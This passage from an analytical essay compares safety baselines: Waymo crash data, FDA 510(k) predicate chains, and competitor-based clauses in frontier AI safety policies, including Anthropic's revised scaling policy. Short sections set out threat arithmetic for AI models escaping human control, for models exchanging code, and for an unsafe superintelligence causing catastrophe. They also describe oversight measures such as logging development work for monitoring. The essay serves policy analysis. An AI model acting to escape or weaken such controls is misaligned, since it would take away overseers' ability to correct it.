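All these comparisons assume that a robotaxi replaces a human driver on the same journey. But the passenger might otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home, and robotaxis also drive empty between customers. If half its miles were empty, a robotaxi would drive two miles for each mile a private car would have driven, and an 82% reduction in injury crashes per mile would be a 64% reduction per journey. Teoh and colleagues note that enough extra traffic could reverse the overall benefit. At Waymo's reported crash rate, that would take more than five and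 a half robotaxi miles for every human-driven mile replaced. This is unlikely where robotaxis mainly replace cars, but the lower crash rate per mile would be a poor argument for replacing buses.

### Who still gets hurt

The reduction is uneven across types of crash. The table gives Waymo's figures for the main types of crash with a reported injury.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
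|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Follows from an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Involves a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Involves a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Involves a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were involved in about 20% of the injury crashes expected with human drivers and 13% of Waymo's, so these figures do not suggest that Waymo has made its passengers safer at the expense of people outside. Teoh and colleagues' data are less clear because they cover less than a fifth of the distance. They found three reportable crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human one, but the 95% interval runs from 62% lower to 269% higher. They found one crash with a pedestrian,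 a rate 76% lower, but that interval is also consistent with no improvement. Waymo's larger count is better evidence that both groups have benefited.

Almost half of the remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions. In Teoh and colleagues' data, another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo car in 13 of the 15 that involved two vehicles. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often, though the second difference could be due to chance. The other driver is usually to blame when a robotaxi is hit from behind, but the robotaxi's passenger can still be injured.

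Passengers are the hardest group to assess. Federal reports give only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt, so nobody can calculate an injury rate per passenger. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 31 of Waymo's 64 reportable crashes also involved an empty Waymo car, and 25 of those 31 caused only property damage. Among the more severe crashes that Jang compared, someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the vehicle was occupied. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap.

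Running a car empty is a real benefit if it spares someone an injury, but it does not make rides safer for passengers. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is a good reason to think occupied cars are safer too, even without a separate rate for them.

Neither analysis gives separate results for children, older people or disabled people, who the British draft says need particular care. As with the harm rate in medicine, the totals also cannot show how many of the people injured in the 183 crashes would have been unhurt if humans had been driving.

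### Why a better average may not be enough

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has persistently criticized judging these vehicles by their average alone. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, he and the law professor William Widen argue that a positive balance of risks is necessary but not sufficient. A fleet could reduce total deaths but kill more pedestrians, just as system X reduced total errors but harmed group B. It could also drive negligently in some situations and offset the harm by driving more safely in others.

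The law does not let human drivers offset their mistakes in this way. Someone who runs a red light and hits a pedestrian cannot escape liability by pointing to 20 years without an accident. Koopman and Widen want the company behind an automated vehicle to owe other people the same duty of care as a human driver. Under their proposal, a court would ask whether a person who drove as the vehicle did would have been negligent, and the fleet's crash rate would not be a defence.

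A fleet with a good safety record can still behave dangerously. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses illegally, and the company recalled its software to correct the fault. The cars had put children at risk without hitting any of them, so comparing injury rates would not have revealed the problem.

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and federal investigators opened an inquiry. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. That comparison starts when the child appears and takes the car's approach speed as given, but a careful driver might have passed the school more slowly. The result therefore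 depends on whether the human driver is assumed only to have excellent reactions or also to anticipate that children may run into the road.

The main objection to Koopman's position is that acting on it could lead to more deaths. If a regulator took Waymo's whole fleet off the road over one kind of mistake, human drivers would replace it and would probably injure more people. But holding a company to a duty of care doesn't have to mean taking its cars off the road. The company can correct the software, avoid the places where the fault appears, and pay the people it injures. Payment also answers part of the complaint against the Kaldor–Hicks test, except when the victim has died.

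The British draft is partly consistent with Koopman's view. One of its ten principles is that automated vehicles should improve road safety for all and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This wording seems to allow an increase that is not disproportionate, but the government explains it more strictly, saying that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. How large an increase is allowed will depend on how ministers interpret "disproportionate".

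### The cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, made the best-known case for accepting imperfect vehicles, in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). Their model adds up road deaths over several decades. In simplified form, the number of deaths in one year is

miles driven × [(1 − s) × h + s × a],

where s is the share of miles that automated vehicles drive, h is the death rate per mile with human drivers and a is the rate with automated vehicles. Kalra and Groves compared allowing automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They varied how fast the vehicles spread, how fast they improve and how long the wait would be. The early start saved more lives in nearly all cases in the short term and in every case in the long term, often more than half a million.

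A simpler example shows what the result depends on. Suppose human drivers cause 40,000 deaths a year, and automated vehicles would drive a fifth of all miles as soon as they were allowed. They would save 800 lives a year if they were 10% safer than human drivers and 6,000 if they were 75% safer. If the better version will be ready in five years regardless, allowing the first version now saves 4,000 lives. If experience on the road also brings the better version forward by a year, that saves another 5,200. But suppose instead that an early disaster leads the government to ban all automated vehicles for a year just as the better version is ready. The ban would lead to 6,000 more deaths, which exceeds the 4,000 lives saved by starting early, so it would have been better to wait.

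Kalra and Groves recognised that public anger over early crashes could undo the benefit. Teoh and colleagues recall that two crashes damaged public confidence and shut down whole programmes. In one, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in the other, a Cruise vehicle dragged an injured pedestrian. The damage did not spread to the whole industry, however. Cruise stopped its driverless service in October 2023, but Waymo's driverless mileage more than quadrupled the following year.

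In practice, it is also hard to confirm that a vehicle is 10% safer. At the human rate of fatal crashes in Teoh and colleagues' data, confirming a reduction that small would take roughly 16 billion miles of driving. For injury crashes, which are far more common, about 90 million miles might be enough at Waymo's benchmark rate. A regulator who applied the 10% rule to a new company would therefore rely on a forecast from simulations and test drives. If the forecast were slightly too optimistic, the regulator would admit a vehicle worse than the drivers it replaced. Requiring a larger improvement leaves room for such errors.

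The model also compares only total deaths, so an early start could count as better even if all the lives saved were those of people in cars and a smaller number of additional deaths fell on pedestrians. Waymo's figures suggest that this trade-off is avoidable, and its advantage over human drivers is now far larger than 10%. The RAND argument is therefore strong against keeping Waymo's present cars off the roads they already use until they are nearly perfect, but it gives much weaker support to a newcomer with no public mileage.

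### How safe the public wants these vehicles to be

Surveys generally find that people want automated vehicles to be much safer than human drivers. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed 499 people in China for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019). They asked some respondents whether they would accept various frequencies of traffic risk from self-driving vehicles, and asked others the same about human-driven vehicles, rather than asking directly how many times safer self-driving vehicles should be. To be equally accepted, self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about 100 times lower than the current risk.

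Waymo is about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers by its own count of injury crashes. That would meet the first of these standards but fall far short of the second. The comparison is loose because people may want a different safety margin for deaths than for minor injuries.

In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan report three studies with 4,566 people in total. Participants were reluctant to use automated vehicles that did not meet extremely high standards. Shariff and colleagues attribute this to two biases that proved hard to overcome: distrust of algorithms and people's belief that they drive better than average. In a 1981 study, Ola Svenson found that 88% of his American participants thought they were safer than the median driver in their group.

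British evidence suggests that the wording of the standard matters. When an earlier government proposed holding self-driving vehicles to the standard of a competent and careful human driver, 56% of the people and organisations that responded were in favour and 39% were against, some because they wanted a higher standard. Respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the public. In six workshops commissioned by the Department for Transport, participants moderately supported the standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. They tended to describe good driving in terms of behaviour rather than crash statistics, and one suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark.

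Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents US state highway safety offices. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Status quo bias may explain part of the double standard he describes, since deaths from familiar causes attract less attention than deaths from new ones.

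But some people have good reasons to want a car that is much safer than the average driver. A driver whose crash risk is half the average would face 80% more risk in a car that was only 10% safer than average. Most drivers could correctly believe they are safer than the mean, because a small number of very dangerous drivers raise the mean risk. Only half can be safer than the median, however, so many of Svenson's participants must still have been wrong.

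Control also matters. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those others impose on them. Drivers can slow down in the rain or stay at home when tired, but a passenger in an automated vehicle has to trust the company's software. It is also reasonable to want a safety margin against shared faults, because a mistake in an update, unlike one driver's bad habit, can affect every car in the fleet on the same day.

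These reasons support a high safety standard before the law forces anyone to give up driving. They are weaker grounds for banning a service that people can choose to use. Passengers who want a car 100 times safer can decline to ride. Pedestrians have no such choice, so they have the strongest claim that automated vehicles should not increase their risk. But they never consented to the risk from drunk or distracted drivers either, and if Waymo's figures are right, a ban in the cities where it operates would expose them to more of that risk.

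## When the baseline is an earlier product or a competitor

How well people drive changes slowly, and no car company controls it. Companies have much more influence over the baseline when it is one of their own earlier products, because each release can become the standard for the next. When the baseline is a competitor's product, the least careful company can lower the standard for everyone.

### How small allowances add up

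Suppose a regulator allows each new version of a product to cause up to 5% more harm than the version before. After ten versions, the product could cause about 63% more harm than the original (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though every version passed. After 15 versions, the harm could more than double. In the invented hospital, ten such updates could raise the number of serious errors from 80 a year to 130. If all 50 extra errors fell on group B, 90 of its 200 patients would suffer one, compared with 40 today.

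The number of releases matters as much as the margin. With a 5% margin, a company that releases one version a year could raise harm by 5% a year, but one that releases a version every month could raise it by 80%. A company can also get a change through by splitting it up. One update that raised harm by 20% would fail, but four updates that each raised it by 4.7% would pass and have the same result.

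Medical statisticians call this problem biocreep. It can arise when a trial shows only that a new drug is not much worse than the standard one, and the new drug then becomes the standard for the next trial. A margin permits this decline but doesn't cause it, and most products improve over time. Still, companies release versions that are worse on some measures. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score was about four points lower than GPT-5.5's on two of Xu and Wu's three tests.

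Comparing every version with the original would limit the total increase to 5%, but it would let a company undo later improvements. If the tenth version halved the harm, the eleventh could double it and still pass. Comparing each version with the safest one so far prevents both problems. That rule is slightly too strict, because the best test results are probably partly due to luck.

### Medical devices and their ancestors

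The United States has used earlier products as a baseline for medical devices since 1976, when Congress required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new devices. Thousands were already on sale at the time. Under a procedure known as 510(k), a manufacturer can get a new device cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, it must also be as safe and effective as the predicate and raise no different questions of safety. Once the FDA clears the device, it can serve as the predicate for another.

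The chain is weak at its start because nobody had systematically tested the devices on sale in 1976. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court noted that the procedure focuses on equivalence, not safety. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, concluded that clearance could not reliably show that a device was safe and effective. It recommended replacing the procedure, but the FDA kept it.

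*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the ASR XL, a hip implant made by DePuy, through a chain of 95 earlier devices spanning more than five decades. The chain included metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because too many failed. DePuy recalled the ASR XL in 2010, after British records showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. Manufacturers can cite different earlier devices (predicates) for different features, so the FDA may clear a combination that nobody has tried in patients.

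Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen examined the 113 device recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered the most serious. Of these, 71% involved devices cleared through 510(k), and 19% involved devices that had gone through the stricter approval process, which usually requires clinical evidence. This is weak evidence against 510(k), since far more devices go through it.

A 2023 study by Kushal Kadakia and colleagues provides a better comparison. They looked at devices that had the most serious type of recall between 2017 and 2021 and found that 44% of those with identifiable predicates had at least one predicate with such a recall. Devices with such a predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a recall of this type themselves. The association doesn't prove that new devices inherited their predicates' faults, since a manufacturer may fix one fault and introduce another. But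 it suggests that the FDA should look harder at a device whose predicate has been recalled. A manufacturer's voluntary recall does not by itself stop other companies from using the recalled device as a predicate.

Most AI-enabled devices reach the American market in the same way. Urs Muehlematter, Christian Bluethgen and Kerstin Vokinger found in 2023 that more than a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) had an immediate predicate without AI. So a program that reads scans can enter the market by being compared with older software that works quite differently.

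Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues (2025) studied 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and they mainly affected devices with little or no clinical evaluation. Most of the devices had no recall, though many were too new to have a long record. John C. Lin and colleagues (2025) found that 95.5% of the public summaries for 691 AI devices gave no demographic information, so a reader could not check whether a device worked equally well for different groups.

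American law now limits drift in one respect. Once the FDA approves a manufacturer's plan for future software changes, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. But only the version that the FDA cleared before the changes can serve as a predicate, the baseline to which other devices are compared.

### Competitors in AI companies' safety policies

An airline probably couldn't persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor's planes had killed more people. Williams and colleagues use a similar aviation example to show how unusual some AI companies' policies are. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety policies for frontier AI, and at least six of them referred, openly or by implication, to competitors' models.

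| Company and date of policy | How other models can affect the decision |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may adjust security if public models with weaker security have similar capabilities |
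| Meta, February 2025 | A model is critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers how much a model adds to available tools, including downloadable models |
| Amazon, February 2025 | It considers help beyond that from public research or existing tools, which might include other models |

Meta's test has the same difficulty as Bradley's case of the two gunmen. If two models could each give an attacker all the help needed, the attack could still occur if either one were unavailable, so neither would be critical. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

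OpenAI's policy sets more conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that another developer has released such a model, and judge that lowering its own safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

If two companies are each required to stay safer than the other, they cannot take turns undercutting each other on safety. But the requirement doesn't protect against a third company that has no such rule. If that company keeps weakening its safeguards, the other two can weaken theirs too, as long as they stay slightly safer than it.

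The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also uses other models as baselines. Developers can skip its security requirements for a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download. The comparison works fairly well here, because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether developers could use competitors' models to justify weaker safety measures.

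The Code separately lets developers do less testing of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must know the reference model well, and the new model must not score higher on relevant capability tests or introduce materially different risks. The reference model must have completed the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. Requiring the assessment gives the comparison a sounder starting point than the American device rules had. The exception for older models is closer to the American treatment of devices sold before 1976, but it does not apply if there are reasonable grounds to think the older model's risks are unacceptable.

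### When matching a weaker rival would add no risk

If an attacker can already get the same help elsewhere, a company that refuses to provide it loses money without protecting anyone. To justify lowering its safeguards on these grounds, the company has to know that a competitor's model is as dangerous as its own and has weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably establish either. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold for stronger protection. It would know even less about a rival's model, because the rival may exaggerate the model's abilities in public and keep some safeguards secret.

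Even with perfect information, matching a competitor's weaker safeguards leaves the total risk of misuse unchanged only if would-be attackers know about the competitor's model and can easily switch to it. Suppose 100 people ask a popular chatbot for help with an attack, and it refuses. Thirty find a less careful competitor that helps them, and the other 70 give up. If the popular chatbot drops its safeguards, the number who get help rises from 30 to 100. The safeguards would make no difference only if all 100 would have switched.

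The models must also pose no more risk together than one does alone. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely, because an attacker could use one model for the part of a task that another does badly. Accidental harms, such as those from bad health advice, also grow with the number of people exposed.

The argument applies least well to loss of control. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, so the second model nearly doubles the risk. The models could also make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

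Such reasoning is more acceptable in some biological research. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk. But those laboratories work under strict regulation, so the comparison doesn't justify adding a careless one. Two laboratories that each have a 1% chance per month of starting a pandemic create almost twice the risk of one.

Courts have dealt with a similar excuse. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill without exposure at that mine. Some legal systems hold all the operators liable anyway, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for an illness they caused together. AI companies might face similar claims, especially if they had recognised a risk and protected people against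 it, then weakened their safeguards.

### A fixed date or today's market

A baseline that includes current models rises with every release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model can then look safe compared with the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable. A company can avoid part of this problem by comparing its model with the tools available at a fixed date, such as 2023.

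Suppose, for illustration, that attackers have a 1% chance of success with 2023 technology, and that each of eight successive models adds half a percentage point. A rule that allows up to half a point above the level already on the market when each model is released would permit all eight, and the chance of success would reach 5%. A rule that allows at most two points above the 2023 level would permit the first four models and block the fifth.

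The Frontier Model Forum has warned of this "risk creep" and suggested that companies adopt more consistent practices. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that companies state which kind of baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

A baseline fixed at one date has limits. By 2026, a company that withheld a model because it exceeded 2023 technology might have little effect on attackers, who could choose from plenty of other post-2023 models. A company can report results against both a moving baseline, which shows the effect of one release, and a fixed one, which shows how far the whole industry has moved. It still needs a limit on absolute risk, since even the technology of 2023 may have allowed more harm than anyone should accept.

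### Three developers and one catastrophe

A participant in an online discussion of marginal risk gave an example of how such a comparison can assign each company only a small part of a shared danger. In the example, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building a superintelligence that could kill everyone, and each is equally likely to be first. The first superintelligence decides the outcome, because a safe one would stop later dangerous ones. Each developer has a 10% chance of making its system safe.

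The chance that at least one developer succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Multiplying by the 90% chance that the first system is unsafe gives an 89.28% chance of catastrophe.

| Number of developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Increase from one more developer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 |

If any one of the three stopped, the chance of catastrophe would fall by only 2.88 percentage points, and each could truthfully report that figure as its marginal risk. The three figures would add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the 89.28 points that would be removed if all three stopped.

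The three marginal shares leave out most of the risk because each developer takes the other two's efforts as given. They would leave out very little if the system were unlikely to be built. If each developer had only a 1% chance of success, the total risk would be about 2.67%, and the marginal shares would add up to 99% of it. Comparison with competitors therefore excuses a developer more as disaster becomes more likely.

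The example leaves out how developers influence each other. Suppose one developer's departure eased the pressure on the remaining two, so that each had a 20% chance of making its system safe instead of 10%. The chance of catastrophe would then fall by 12.48 percentage points, to 76.8%. A calculation that holds everyone else's behaviour fixed cannot include such effects or show what an agreement among all three could achieve.

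### Anthropic's change of policy

Until 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a promise about absolute risk. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep risks below acceptable levels. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its protections if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

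Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy on 24 February that separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if others do not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, explains why. If one developer paused to improve safety while others went ahead without strong safeguards, those others would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy, and the world could become less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened.

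The three-developer example shows that this argument supports staying in the race only while the developer remains safer than its competitors. Suppose one developer has a 40% chance of making its system safe and the other two still have a 10% chance each. The chance of catastrophe is then 79.36%. If the careful developer leaves, it rises to 86.4%, so staying is better for everyone. But if the careful developer stays and lowers its safeguards to match the others, the chance rises to 89.28%, which is worse than if it had left.

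It also depends on the developer not making its competitors more dangerous. Suppose that if the careful developer left, the other two would feel less pressure and each have a 20% chance of making its system safe. Its departure would then reduce the chance of catastrophe to 76.8%. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic acknowledges that it may help less careful developers catch up, because they can copy its methods, train on its models' outputs, or attract investment by pointing to its success. It considers the overall effect of speeding up AI development unclear, since speed might also help democracies keep their lead over authoritarian states.

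Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to say when it thinks its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If it judges that the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on a marginal-risk argument to go ahead, it must also publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, must both approve the risk report. Normally the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide.

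These rules make it harder to overlook a high absolute risk because the marginal risk is low. But Anthropic itself decides whether the industry's risk is high and how much it relied on the comparison. In February it judged the risks from its models to be low, with a caveat about speeding up other developers. It said the benefits of staying at the frontier might matter more to its argument if risks rose.

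The policy also contains commitments that depend on competitors. These mostly apply to models that Anthropic calls highly capable, meaning that they pass its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
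| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires Anthropic to delay in a close race with one careless competitor. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases that the table doesn't cover, but it doesn't promise to. If even one developer lacks a convincing safety argument, Anthropic no longer has to match the others. The absolute promise would have mattered most in such a race, but Anthropic thinks that keeping the promise unilaterally there could do harm.

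### Was the old promise worth keeping?

One Anthropic employee, defending the change in a personal capacity, pointed out that the company had always been free to revise its policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but people had formed the impression that the commitments were binding. The wording of the earlier exception supports this defence, though it also means that the old promise protected the public less than it seemed to.

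The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Williams works, gives a mixed assessment in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't keep. It welcomes the risk reports and published safety goals, although these still rely largely on what the company says about itself. Its main worry is that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return, in which case Anthropic's response to a possible race would help start one.

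In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz worries more about whether companies will keep any threshold once it becomes inconvenient. He praises Anthropic for reporting both absolute and marginal risk and for disclosing embarrassing mistakes. But if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. He would prefer companies to keep commitments they now think mistaken, even at some real disadvantage to themselves, because a commitment offers little assurance if the company drops it whenever it changes its mind.

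Anthropic's August 2026 risk report concluded that continued development passed a cost-benefit test, partly because the company sets a good example and shares information. Mowshowitz finds some merit in these claims but says the company could hardly be objective. He also points out that OpenAI paused its training runs for two weeks after serious safety failures and did not lose its position to China. Two weeks is too short to show the effects of a long pause, but it is evidence against assuming that every pause means falling behind.

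In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive makes the case for taking part in frontier AI development (Amodei, 2026). He argues that the size of the risks depends on how developers train and test their models, and on whether they are willing, or required, to hold one back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed in advance. This is a good reason to want careful developers at the frontier, and an equally good reason to want rules that make the others careful, because a voluntary decision to hold back is hardest to keep when a competitor is close behind.

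### After the research threshold

The choice of baseline can determine whether stronger measures apply under Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A company meets the threshold if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have otherwise. For example, if effective computing power would ordinarily be multiplied by 9 each year, doubling the pace would multiply it by 81.

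The policy's threshold requires a doubling relative to both of two baselines: the pace of progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest sustained pace it has observed without such help. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace, but AI kept it steady. AI would have doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened, but not compared with the past, so the threshold would not apply. Anthropic made this explicit in July 2026, arguing that a steady pace need not lead to the further acceleration that the threshold is meant to catch. However, a steady pace could still bring dangerous models sooner than people would have built them without AI.

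Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The nonprofit evaluator METR, which saw an unredacted version, accepts in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

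On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because the test covers both observed and expected doublings. Waiting for benchmark results could mean acting only after the research that caused the acceleration was finished. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. Competition, which makes Anthropic reluctant to promise a pause, also limits what the public can learn about whether one is needed.

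Meeting the threshold did not automatically stop anything. The company's plans for this stage include researching much stronger security, testing its models' behaviour more systematically, and keeping records of all critical AI development work for other AI systems to search for signs of danger. An outside reviewer must also examine any risk report that covers highly capable models if redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions.

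Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision by 12 November. The company was still assessing the data and implications, and promised further reports. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December, still listed version 3.4 as current. Under that version, whether Anthropic has to delay a highly capable model depends partly on how close its competitors are and how good their safeguards are. Williams and colleagues think these are the facts companies find hardest to establish.
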